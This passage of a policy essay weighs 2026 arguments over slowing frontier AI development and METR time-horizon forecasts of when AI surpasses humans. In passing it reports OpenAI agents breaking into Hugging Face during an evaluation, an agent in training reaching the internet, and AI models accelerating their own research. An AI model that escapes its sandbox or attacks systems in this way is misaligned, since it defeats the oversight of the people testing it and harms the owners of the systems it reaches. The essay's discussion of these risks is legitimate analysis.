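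Amodei therefore accepts much of what Harari told the summit. According to Kahn's January article, he thought AI as capable as all humans could arrive within two years, much sooner than Harari's outer limit. He agrees that commercial competition makes the risks worse and that humans could lose control of AI. But he denies that building AI is close to madness. He believes developers can make it safe, and says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

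That makes him a good example of Harari's trust paradox. He does not trust authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, but he expects people will be able to trust the AI Anthropic builds. He would answer that this trust has to be earned through careful training, outside inspection and enough time, which is a better answer than the one Harari says he usually gets.

Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but he thinks Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead more than he demonstrates it. It is unclear which capabilities count as a lead, or how a slightly better model leads to military domination when manufacturing, energy and alliances matter too. Bauschard also asks why anyone should assume that the United States would still control an AI powerful enough to outweigh all of those. Amodei could reply that he is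 asking for time because it might not, but then an American lead is valuable only if the United States uses up some of it to gain that time.

### What the other leaders endorsed

Some headlines made the response to Amodei sound like a joint programme. Gulf News ran *Anthropic boss calls for AI slowdown, Altman and Musk agree* with a summary in which all three called for a slowdown, stronger safeguards and government-backed oversight.

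Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, had promised something narrower. In a short post, which *Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026) reproduces, he agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and said OpenAI had been discussing this for weeks. He called independent evaluators with employee-like access, the first of Amodei's three steps, a great idea and said OpenAI would have them too. He did not mention government oversight, an agreement between companies, or China.

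The evidence is thinner for Elon Musk, who owns xAI. In *Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development*, Isaac (2026) reported in *The New York Times* that Musk, Altman and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had all written posts agreeing that development needs to slow down. *The Times of Israel*, using agency reports, wrote that Musk agreed with Amodei's assessment. In these general statements, neither Musk nor Hassabis commits to a particular rate of progress or says he would slow down if others didn't.

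Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft AI was not on Isaac's list, but *AI失控威脅人類生存 業界巨頭罕見籲減速*, a round-up of foreign reports by the Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒 (2026), says that he, Altman, Musk and Hassabis all supported letting outside companies into their systems to help keep AI safe. This matches Altman's own post, but the round-up is a second-hand source for the other three and doesn't specify how much access they had in mind.

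Suleyman said that controlling superintelligence would be the greatest challenge of the twenty-first century, and he criticised Anthropic for developing models that imitate human consciousness. According to 夏一新, Suleyman objects to deliberately shaping AI to appear to have feelings, welfare or even rights. This objection is close to Harari's worry about legal personhood, but it does not commit Suleyman to slowing down.

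The episode is easy to overinterpret. Five competitors who rarely agree had apparently agreed that outsiders should look inside their companies, and at least four had spoken in favour of a slower pace, though none had said how much slower.

### The case for keeping up the pace

Trump said that AI should go "full speed ahead" and called the worries about it a hoax that helps China, according to 商傳媒, whose Chinese wording may not match his English exactly. The Times of Israel reported that he blamed "very negative forces" for raising exaggerated concerns. He telephoned Huang on stage at the All-In Summit, a conference in Los Angeles. According to 夏一新's summary of the call, Trump said that the United States must not stop developing AI out of fear, and Huang immediately agreed.

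The argument works even if the risks are real, provided AI will determine which country has the stronger economy and army. If the United States slows down and China doesn't, the same dangerous technology still arrives, perhaps a little later, but under the control of a government Americans have less reason to trust. The United States would have given up its lead and gained almost no safety. Amodei made much the same argument in January, and Harari's warning about concentrated power strengthens it.

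Calling the concern a hoax weakens Trump's argument. If AI is powerful enough to settle the contest between the United States and China, it seems powerful enough to do serious damage by accident. It's also not obvious that a slowdown would help China. 商傳媒 reports that Chinese state media accused Amodei of using Cold War tactics to protect an American monopoly on advanced technology. Each side has described the same proposal as a trick that benefits the other, which suggests that neither has thought carefully about what would happen if both slowed down.

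The administration has also been less single-minded than the president's remarks suggest. In his November essay, Amodei praises the White House for setting up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, and says the administration's Accord on Super Intelligence advocated steps similar to his proposal for embedded evaluators.

Trump agrees with Harari that there is a race, and would be glad to hear that nobody in America is slowing down. But he denies that the risks are serious enough to justify restraint. He could accept Harari's ten-year forecast and still make this argument, and the faster AI improves, the more it would matter to him who wins.

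Huang's case for continuing does not depend on China. 夏一新 reports that he told the All-In Summit that AI safety deserves serious attention, but that nobody should treat predictions of the end of civilisation as conclusions backed by scientific evidence. When an AI system causes an accident, he wants engineers to find the root cause, as they would after any other engineering accident, and then improve the test environments, monitoring, safety evaluations and outside audits. He did not think an accident was a reason to slow the whole industry.

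He has a point about the forecasts. 商傳媒 mentions an Anthropic researcher who put the risk of human extinction above ten per cent. There are no past cases from which to calculate such a figure, so it is a personal judgement even when an expert makes it. The engineering approach also has an excellent record. Commercial flying became very safe largely because investigators worked out the cause of each crash and made the industry fix it.

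But engineers sometimes stop using a technology while they look for the cause of an accident. After two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed and killed 346 people, regulators around the world grounded the model in March 2019, and the American regulator kept it grounded for 20 months. Learning from accidents also works only if people survive them and can still change the design. That is a safe assumption for aircraft, but Huang and Amodei disagree about whether it is safe for AI, so the assumption can't settle their dispute.

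Huang is sceptical that recursive self-improvement would suddenly get out of control. He accepts that AI already helps develop the next generation of AI. But he points out that companies evaluate, test and verify a model before formally deploying it, and concludes that people still have ways to control the process. The Hugging Face break-in complicates this argument because it happened during an evaluation, one of the safeguards Huang relies on.

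Harari and Amodei both want monitoring and outside checks, so they are closer on practical measures than the headlines suggest, but they disagree about what should happen while the checks are under way. Huang agrees with Harari that AI will keep getting more powerful, but he denies that the evidence supports a warning about losing control of the world, or that slowing the race is the right response to what has gone wrong so far.

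### What delay would cost

Opponents of a slowdown can draw some of their best arguments from Amodei, who believes that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years. His father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later, and Amodei himself survived an early cancer that would have been untreatable fifty years ago. If he is right about AI, a delay would harm people whose diseases it could have cured sooner, although nobody could ever identify those people.

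Cancer kills about ten million people a year worldwide. If AI were going to halve that, delaying it by one year would mean about five million more deaths. This probably overstates the deaths that pacing would cause, because researchers could keep using existing models, and new drugs would still need years of clinical trials no matter how capable the AI that designed them.

A delay might also prevent a catastrophe. With about eight billion people alive, reducing the chance of extinction by a tenth of a percentage point would save eight million lives on average. A very small reduction in the risk would therefore justify a year's delay, but without any reduction the delay would be a terrible mistake. Nobody can measure that reduction, and Huang could fairly call it another number without science behind it, but people who are confident that it is zero have no better evidence.

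Harari should say more about these drawbacks. He praises AI's potential in medicine and wants people to use existing models there, but he doesn't say how many of the benefits would have to wait for more capable ones.

### Who gains from safety rules

Many people who are not especially attached to speed distrust the call for a slowdown because of who is making it. 夏一新 describes the usual suspicion that AI companies, by talking constantly about catastrophe, present themselves as the natural guardians of a dangerous technology. If safety reviews then make development more expensive, the largest companies can best afford them, and a smaller competitor may never get started. Amodei complains in his September essay that critics have accused Anthropic of hype and of regulatory capture, in which companies bend regulation to their own advantage.

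In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Dave Karpf (2026), who often dissects technology executives' manifestos, gives the charge more substance. He agrees with Amodei that a commercial race to the bottom makes serious harm more likely, and like Harari he rejects the idea that any particular AI future is inevitable. But he points out that when Anthropic's chief executive proposed slowing the race, the company was winning it, preparing to sell shares to the public, and boasting of a potential market of $30 trillion.

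In a newsletter published the same day, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) added that Amodei was very concerned about AI but not concerned enough to delay the share sale. He also attacked the comparison between embedded evaluators and banking supervisors. Banks listen to supervisors because the government can impose serious penalties on them, but evaluators invited in by a company have no such power behind them. This objection is stronger than the one about motives because it would apply even if Amodei's motives were entirely good.

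Amodei's second essay partly addresses the criticism that he wanted companies to supervise themselves. He proposed that American law require risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and broader measures to pace frontier development. In *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, published in the conservative *National Review*, Terry (2026) saw a businessman asking the government to impose his own rules on all his competitors, and said his proposals had been poorly received outside Anthropic.

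A separate argument concerns antitrust law, which generally forbids competitors from agreeing to restrict what they produce. An agreement to delay new models could look very much like a cartel. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request for an exemption "a ruse". Miller, an antitrust lawyer, is less accusing in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, but he also doubts how badly companies need one. He thinks existing law leaves developers more room to work together on safety than the debate suggests. That room probably covers sharing test methods more comfortably than agreeing to hold back products, which a slowdown would require.

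The strength of the self-interest charge depends on the rule. An audit that costs every developer the same amount favours the rich ones. A speed limit that applies only at the frontier restricts the leaders most and lets others catch up, so a leader would have little selfish reason to want one. But Amodei says coordinated pacing would let developers do the work "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". Such a slowdown would preserve the existing order, with Anthropic near the top. The leaders would readily accept it, but it would be hard to persuade anyone else, especially China.

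None of this shows the danger is imaginary. Coxon gave up a job at one of the most valuable companies in the field to say it was real. Amodei's interests are a good reason for someone else to write the rules, as Karpf wanted.

### Powerful AI and slow institutions

Amodei, Trump and Harari all assume that developments at the frontier will quickly matter everywhere else. The researchers Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan question this in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, published in November 2026. They consider AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving fast, but they think the pace of its effects will depend mainly on how quickly people and organisations change, and much less on how quickly the models do.

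Factories could buy electric motors from the 1880s, but much of the productivity gain came only in the 1920s, after owners had rebuilt their factories around the motors and workers had learned new ways of working. A better motor in 1890 would not have brought that gain much sooner. Similarly, a hospital that buys an excellent diagnostic system still has to decide who is liable for its mistakes, connect it to old records and persuade doctors to use it.

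The three authors also see a growing gap between tasks with checkable answers and more open-ended ones. A computer can check whether a proof is valid or a program passes its tests, so a model can practise on millions of such problems. But a computer can't check in the same way whether a company chose the right strategy or a court judged wisely. The authors take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, but they don't assume that this would end in superintelligence.

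They want institutional reform and, above all, more *resilience*, the ability of a society to withstand harm and recover from it. They regard resilience as the most neglected defence against the risks of AI. For cyberattacks, it would include finding and repairing weaknesses in hospital computers before an attacker does, and keeping backups that work. Much of this would be useful against both AI agents and human attackers.

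Amodei starts from similar observations but reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a June essay, he compares political institutions to Treebeard, the sentient tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello to another tree. He writes that four years earlier AI models could hardly produce one sensible line of code, and that by June they were writing most of the leading developers' software. In *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*, Leicht and Singer (2026) also think that most institutions, including governments, can't keep up. Amodei sees slow institutions as the danger because AI will act before they respond, while Kapoor and his co-authors also see them as a reason to expect the effects of AI to take time to spread.

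Both can be right about different effects. An employer has to reorganise before AI can replace an accounts department, but OpenAI's agents were able to break into Hugging Face without it adopting anything first. Slow adoption therefore protects much less against attacks and accidents than against unemployment. Competition can also speed up adoption, as in Harari's examples of finance and war, where anyone who waits for the careful version loses clients or battles.

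Kapoor and his co-authors therefore accept Harari's claim that AI will be transformative, and they share his interest in how it affects institutions. They don't accept that current progress naturally leads to superintelligence, or that we could tell when humans will lose control from the date on which AI surpasses them. If they are right, slowing frontier AI development by a year would improve safety less than Amodei hopes. It would also lead to fewer deaths than his opponents fear, since new models would not have reached most patients in that year anyway.

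Audrey Tang also rejects the choice between speeding up and slowing down, but for a different reason. In the September interview that SayIt archived, Tang said the growth of AI's capabilities was good in itself, and the question was whether society's ability to check for damage could keep pace. People had well over a decade to adjust their laws and habits to the internet and social media, but AI tools improve month by month. Each use also needs its own kind of checking, because a test for bad code won't reveal whether a model is manipulating people.

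That is why Tang would treat AI systems according to their purpose. People can work out how to check an AI that only folds proteins or only folds clothes. The hardest kind to check is one that can do anything and whose users don't know what they want from it, so they let it decide. Tang therefore proposes speeding up the safe uses and moving computing power to them.

Tang applied the same reasoning to AI that trains AI. When OpenAI introduced its GPT-5.6 models in July, it said the larger model, Sol, had carried out the later stages of training for the smaller one, Luna. Researchers gave Sol fairly brief instructions, and it chose the settings, allocated the computer chips and launched the run. Tang didn't find this especially dangerous, because the smaller model usually remains less capable than the one that trained it. Tang's worry is that a large model will train a still larger one that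 it can't understand.

It is hard to decide what counts as safe. Tang's own example of an invention with side effects is the CFC refrigerant. People welcomed it because it was much less likely to explode than earlier refrigerants, and by the standards of the day it was a known safe use, but it turned out to deplete the ozone layer. Somebody would also have to make companies move their chips from lucrative general-purpose models to specialised ones. Tang's proposal is therefore more a fairly demanding way of regulating the race than an alternative to regulation.

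Tang accepts Harari's claim that AI could become impossible to stop if the checks on it fall behind, but puts less weight on extinction, because irreversible harm would be bad enough. If an attack destroyed the video calls and shared documents that governments rely on, they would be unable to coordinate in the next pandemic, which could then do dozens of times more harm. Tang rejects Harari's suggestion that AI in general should develop a little more slowly.

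### Where the positions part

*The Pacing of the Frontier* argues that sincere disagreements about AI policy usually stem from different expectations about how fast AI will progress and what it will be able to do. That explains a good deal, but Amodei and Kapoor could agree on the date when AI outperforms experts at most intellectual tasks and still disagree by decades about when this would change how a country works. Harari forecasts when AI will reach that level, but his warning depends on how soon countries would change as a result.

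Whether anyone is slowing down also depends on what counts as slowing down. Amodei can point to the evaluators his company has let in and to a delay, but a company can do both while frontier AI development as a whole moves as fast as before. To refute Harari in the sense that matters, Amodei would have to show that frontier development is moving more slowly than it otherwise would have.

People also imagine very different ways humans could lose control. Amodei imagines a swarm of agents that takes over the internet within a year, and Harari imagines a president who signs what the AI recommends because she has no other advice. A speed limit on new models might well prevent the first, but it would do little about the second, which could happen with existing models. The reforms that Kapoor and his co-authors want look more useful there. Huang thinks ordinary engineering can deal with accidents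 as they happen, so his view depends a lot on whether the first really bad one leaves time for a second attempt.

Finally, Amodei and Trump differ most on whether rivals can coordinate. If the United States and China could each verify that the other was slowing down, Trump's argument from competition would lose its main premise. If they can't, Amodei's third step fails, and by his own reasoning the United States has to stay ahead. He would then be recommending a policy close to Trump's, though with better inspections.

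## Will AI surpass humans within a decade?

Harari's forecast is hard to test without first deciding what AI has to surpass humans at. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, its president, Greg Brockman, said that artificial general intelligence (AGI) was here, Latent Space reported. In a survey a few months earlier, experts had given a median date of 2050 for AGI. Brockman and the experts could all see roughly what the models could do, but they had very different standards for AGI.

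AI could surpass humans in three senses. It could beat experts at set tasks, where someone else has defined the problem and can check the answer. It could do whole jobs, which also involves working out what needs doing, dealing with colleagues and noticing when the instructions are wrong. Or it could reach superintelligence. AI already beats experts at many set tasks, and most of the serious disagreement is about whole jobs. Nobody can measure progress towards superintelligence directly, so people guess at it from progress on tasks and jobs.

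### How METR measures time horizons

The best-known measurements come from METR, the nonprofit evaluator that Amodei wants inside AI companies. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced METR's main measure, the *time horizon*. This is the length of task that an AI model completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human.

METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt each task, and records how long their successful attempts take. They have about five years' experience on average. It then runs an AI agent on the same tasks, six times each, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains. Agents tend to succeed at short tasks and fail at long ones, so METR fits a curve of roughly this form:

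P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

P is the chance that the agent completes a task that takes a human t hours, h is the time horizon, and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half. Shorter tasks have a higher chance of success. If b were 1, for example, a model with a 27-hour horizon would reach 80 per cent success only on tasks of under seven hours.

A time horizon measures how hard a task is, not how long an AI can work alone. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. Success also varies among tasks of similar length, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean an even chance on every two-hour task. GPT-5, which had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes, always completed about a third of the tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.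 A thousand one-hour problems don't count as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could divide them up.

In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models had reached time horizons of up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks with checkable answers. The figure had been about an hour in March 2025. They put the doubling time at about 3.6 months.

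The November doubling time of about 110 days is shorter than METR's earlier estimates. In January, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gave about 196 days for the whole record, which starts in 2019, and about 131 days for the period since 2023. *METR Time Horizons* (2026), an essay from early that year, predicted that progress would probably slow in 2026 or 2027. It attributed much of the recent speed to increased spending on reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, and argued that this spending could not keep growing so fast once it made up a sizable share of the total. There was no sign of a slowdown by November, but one could still come in 2027.

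People who track these numbers professionally have underestimated them too. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a METR researcher wrote in March that the old trend implied a horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026, and that forecasts made a month earlier already felt much too conservative.

### Extrapolating the trend

At 3.6 months per doubling, going from 27 hours to a working month of about 167 hours would take 2.6 doublings, or about 9 months. Going from 27 hours to a working year of 2,000 hours would take 6.2 doublings, or about 22 months.

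The answer depends on which doubling time one uses. Growth from one hour to 27 hours between March 2025 and November 2026 is 4.75 doublings in 20 months, or one every 4.2 months. That is a little slower than METR's fitted trend, which doesn't have to pass exactly through those two points.

| Doubling time | A working month (167 hours) | A working year (2,000 hours) |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months (METR, November 2026) | August 2027 | September 2028 |
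| 4.2 months (the two endpoints alone) | October 2027 | January 2029 |
| 6.5 months (the whole record since 2019) | April 2028 | March 2030 |

All of these dates fall well within Harari's decade. The horizon would stay below a working year until October 2036 only if its doubling time averaged about 19 months, more than five times the November figure. That could happen, but it would be an abrupt slowdown from the trend since 2019.

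However, multiplying task length by the same factor does not always add the same difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that it does. Between about two and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for AI, so going from three minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. This makes some of the early progress less impressive than it seemed. It weakens the extrapolation above much less, because that starts from 27 hours, and outside the two-to-30-minute range difficulty rose fairly steadily with the logarithm of the time humans need. Nobody knows whether this pattern holds for tasks that take a month or a year.

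The larger problem is that a time horizon doesn't measure everything a job requires. Succeeding half the time is impressive in research, where someone can discard the failures, but useless in a payroll department. Most of the tasks are also software tasks with clear instructions and automatic scoring. METR compares its two-hour tasks to what a new hire or freelance contractor could do in two hours, not what someone who knows the project could do. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* objects that people share the graph as if it showed that AI may soon replace much of the knowledge workforce. METR itself says an eight-hour horizon would not mean AI could automate all jobs.

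The trend also may not hold, since it has depended on rapid growth in computing power, which could slow. But AI might speed up its own development, as Amodei fears. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined this from inside the company. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the assessment found capabilities advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to three times. The assessment reportedly attributed most of the acceleration to AI doing AI research, and found no bottleneck that would stop it going further.

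Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, and METR says much of it could support several interpretations. Outsiders therefore have to take the conclusion largely on trust. METR (2026) separately evaluated Claude Mythos 5.2 and called it a substantial improvement on tasks with checkable answers, but thought it probably could not fully automate AI research.

### Open problems in mathematics

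Mathematics is the clearest case of AI surpassing people at set tasks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98 per cent on the top tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level problems, and had already helped solve long-standing open problems.

The most famous result came in November 2026, when AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859 that all the interesting points at which the zeta function equals zero lie on a single line. Those points govern how the prime numbers are spread among the other whole numbers, so hundreds of later theorems depended on the hypothesis being true. Generations of the best mathematicians had tried and failed to prove it.

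This shows that AI can do more than recombine what people already know how to do, at least in mathematics. But few fields suit AI so well. A computer can check the proof, and the problem was already stated precisely, which is rarely true of the problems a hospital manager or a diplomat faces.

### Whole jobs

The gap that Kapoor and his co-authors see between checkable and open-ended tasks shows up in METR's own results. Besides the time-horizon tasks, METR gave models work that calls for judgement, such as designing new tests of AI. Its researchers considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in *MIT Technology Review*. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline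 above the bar" at designing tests, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tested six recent models on tasks from its own work, as Hong (2026) describes in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*. People graded the results by hand against the standard Epoch expects of its employees, and none of the models met it on any task. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged about 82 per cent and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra 65 per cent, although the two are roughly level on Epoch's index of benchmark scores.

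Like clever but hurried junior researchers, the models reused existing ideas, stopped at their first attempt and had difficulty identifying the findings that mattered. They also rated their own output above better work by humans. This fault is more serious, because a model that can't detect when its work is unfinished needs someone else to check it. Two Claude models did reach a contractor's level at analysing a data centre.

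At an average of 82 per cent, an employer would still have to pay someone to find and repair the faults in a report, so closing the remaining gap is worth a great deal. Models could go from nearly useless to very useful in a job over quite a short period, once they need less checking. Epoch employs researchers, whose work is harder to hand over than most office work, so failing there doesn't show that models would fail everywhere.

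Tests across a wider range of work gave similarly low scores. The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis, and human judges decide whether a paying client would accept the result. In July 2026 the best agent, which used Claude Fable 5, succeeded on 15.8 per cent of projects, up from a best score of 2.5 per cent when the index launched, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. In June the testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026) published results for 91 office tasks that involve thousands of messy files and conflicting demands. The same model came first overall but met every requirement on only 3 per cent of the tasks. Anthropic has released better models since, so both scores are probably out of date.

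The writer Ramez Naam thinks such results undermine the famous graph altogether. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) uses data that OpenAI and Google have published on how their own staff use AI. He finds that, at 80 per cent reliability, horizons estimated from benchmarks are 33 times as long as horizons estimated from OpenAI's data for matching models, and 41 times as long as those from Google's. In his starkest comparison, the estimated horizon for the best models on 1 September was 26.7 hours based on benchmarks, but about 12 minutes based on use by OpenAI's staff. He adds that OpenAI's figure grew far more slowly between June and October than the forecasts had predicted.

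The direction of Naam's finding is convincing, because OpenAI itself says its models do worse on work its employees assign than on METR's original tasks. The size of the gap is less certain. His benchmark figures are estimates converted from another index, not METR's own measurements. Employees also tend to give better models harder work, so the measured horizon could rise slowly even if models were improving fast. Still, someone who used METR's graph to predict when AI could replace an accountant would probably be years too early.

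### What forecasters expect

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI scientists, industry figures, economists and *superforecasters*, people with an unusually good record of predicting events. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026 it asked them about artificial general intelligence, under an unusually strict definition. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a commercially available system would have to do two things:

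1. In every mainly non-physical occupation, outperform a professional better than 90 per cent of the others, on at least 90 per cent of the economically useful non-physical tasks.
2. Cost no more than five times as much to run as equivalent human labour.

The panel estimated the chance that more than half its members would agree before 2100 that such a system existed, and the year they would expect this if it happened. The median expert put the chance at 80 per cent and the year at 2050. Superforecasters gave the same chance but put the year at 2047.

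There is a lot of uncertainty around those medians. Assuming the milestone comes this century, the experts gave it a 25 per cent chance of arriving by 2039 and a 75 per cent chance by 2065. Multiplying 25 per cent by the 80 per cent chance that it comes this century gives roughly 20 per cent by 2039. Their forecasts therefore imply a chance of less than one in five that AI will surpass people in this sense by Harari's limit of October 2036.

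The panel's record on faster-moving questions suggests it is too cautious. In the same survey, the experts' median forecast for the longest time horizon at 80 per cent reliability was 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. The median expert didn't expect eight hours until 2030, and a sample of the general public said 2037. Reaching eight hours from the May figure takes about 1.4 doublings, which would take five months at the pace METR reported in November.

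The Riemann hypothesis is a second embarrassment for forecasters. It was one of the Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a million-dollar prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reported that the median expert, when first asked in 2025, gave a 60 per cent chance that AI would solve one of these problems, or substantially help to, by 2040. A success in 2026 doesn't contradict that forecast, but hardly anyone who gives 60 per cent by 2040 expects a success the next year.

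Both of the panel's misses, though, were on set tasks in mathematics and code. They don't justify bringing its date for whole jobs forward by the same number of years, because evidence from Epoch and the Remote Labor Index suggests that AI is taking longer to master jobs than set tasks.

Anthropic's surveys show that its staff expect far more of AI by 2030 than the American public does. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports that 91 per cent of responding staff expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by then, against 39 per cent of American adults. A Korean summary, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), gives the samples as 1,334 staff and 10,980 adults, surveyed in August. On average, staff expected AI to be able to do the work that fills 75 per cent of their own working hours by 2030, compared with 28 per cent among Americans with jobs.

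Making a Nobel-level discovery is a much lower standard than beating the top professionals in every occupation, because a model needs only one brilliant result and can be bad at everything else. The Riemann proof would arguably have qualified if there were a Nobel Prize for mathematics. So the 91 per cent figure and the panel's 2050 date contradict each other less than they seem to.

### Why the dates are so far apart

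Much of the spread comes from these definitions. Because the panel's question says "every", a single profession could delay the date for years after AI had overtaken people in the rest. The requirement that most of the panel agree could delay it too, because experts may argue for a while about whether it has happened. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), by the forecasters of the AI Futures Project, uses a far less demanding milestone called the Automated Coder. An AI reaches it when the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. That could happen long before AI can do a head teacher's job well.

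Definitions can't explain the gap in Anthropic's surveys, because both groups answered mostly the same questions. They also largely agreed about what AI could already do. They differed over how fast it would improve, probably partly because of their own experience with it. Among those who use AI at work, 59 per cent of the staff said it cut the time for a suitable task to a quarter or less, against 26 per cent of American adults. Anthropic's staff write a lot of code, which is what AI does best, so they may assume that AI will change other people's work in the same way. They have also chosen to work at an AI company, and many of them stand to become rich if AI improves as fast as they expect.

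The remaining disagreement is over whether a steep trend will continue. If METR's trend line is extended, AI will be able to complete tasks that take a person a working year by about 2028. People who reason from earlier technologies expect obstacles that don't yet show in the data, such as a shortage of tasks with answers a computer can check, or institutions that take decades to adapt. Extending the line has predicted progress better since 2019, but only on the kind of task METR measures.

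### How far "at most a decade" holds up

Harari's timeline is too cautious for well-defined tasks with checkable answers. AI has already surpassed nearly everyone at many of them. The length of the software tasks it can complete keeps doubling, and even if each doubling took several times as long as it does now, by 2036 AI would still be able to complete tasks that take a person a year.

Ten years is a reasonable forecast for AI surpassing humans at whole jobs. The models do not yet meet Epoch's standard, but the Remote Labor Index score rose sixfold between its launch and July 2026, and the experts who give later dates have repeatedly underestimated AI. It would not be surprising if AI outperformed most professionals at most desk work by 2036. But "at most" implies that a later date is close to impossible, and nobody has evidence for this. The median expert thinks a later date is much more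 likely than not under the panel's strict definition, and even someone who discounts that opinion heavily should give a later date a substantial chance.

Superintelligence is even further from anything METR or Epoch can test. The case for it arriving within ten years rests mainly on recursive self-improvement. If METR is right that AI has already doubled the pace of progress at Anthropic, that is a good reason to take the possibility seriously, but not to set a date by which it must happen.

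So "at most a decade" does not hold as an upper bound for two of the three things Harari might mean. If the summary of his speech is accurate, the phrase works better as a rhetorical way of telling his audience that the change will matter within their own working lives. His wording to *The Economist* in August, "quite likely", was easier to defend and nearly as alarming. A government that saw even a one-in-five chance of such a change by 2036 would have to start preparing now, because negotiating a treaty or building a regulator can take most of a decade.

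## Is anyone slowing down?

In the three months before Harari's keynote, OpenAI repeatedly stopped part of its work on new models. It resumed training its most capable models on 1 October but did not announce this until 23 October, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). If Harari spoke before 23 October, he told his audience that nobody was slowing down when, as far as the public knew, a leading developer had stopped.

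"Slowing down" can mean four different things. A developer can keep making progress at a lower rate. It can pause and then resume at its previous pace. It can hold back one dangerous ability, such as hacking, while improving everything else. Or governments and investors can force it to slow down. The lower rate matters most to Harari's argument, because he wants a slowdown to give people time to adapt.

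### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI restricted its own work four times between July and October 2026. The restriction in September was the broadest.

| When | What OpenAI stopped | How it ended |
|---|---|---|
| By 20 July | Staff access to a model built for long tasks | Limited access returned, with more monitoring |
| After the Hugging Face break-in in July | Frontier models running code or using internet tools in its research clusters | Each kind of work resumed separately, under new controls |
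| Two weeks, announced on 18 August | Reinforcement learning on the latest models it planned to release | Training resumed, but the largest planned run stayed on hold |
| 20 September to 1 October | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | Training resumed without internet access |

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) explains that the July restriction on staff access followed failures that the company's tests had not caught. The next two appear in its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), and the September dates come from its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November.

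OpenAI paused in August because of the break-in and early evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might be dangerously good at hacking. Smaller training runs and evaluations continued. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) describes the delay as possibly the first public case of a frontier developer slowing a model specifically because of its hacking ability. On 1 September, two weeks after announcing the pause, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* that the model had reached the company's "Critical" level. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them in many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step. OpenAI set out stronger safeguards for releasing such a model rather than concluding that it should keep it to itself.

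In September OpenAI paused more of its work, after an agent in training reached the internet. ChatGPT and the service that other companies build on continued as normal, according to 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026). But OpenAI also abandoned the agent's training run and planned to start a new one with more work on alignment. Discarding a frontier run could easily cost more than an eleven-day delay.

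These pauses were expensive, and OpenAI made them without waiting for its rivals. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that, a few days before the August announcement, Anthropic had said it wouldn't need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. 北京商报 says Anthropic later moved about 150 product engineers to safety and reliability work and paused non-essential training. The newspaper doesn't say how long that lasted or what counted as essential.

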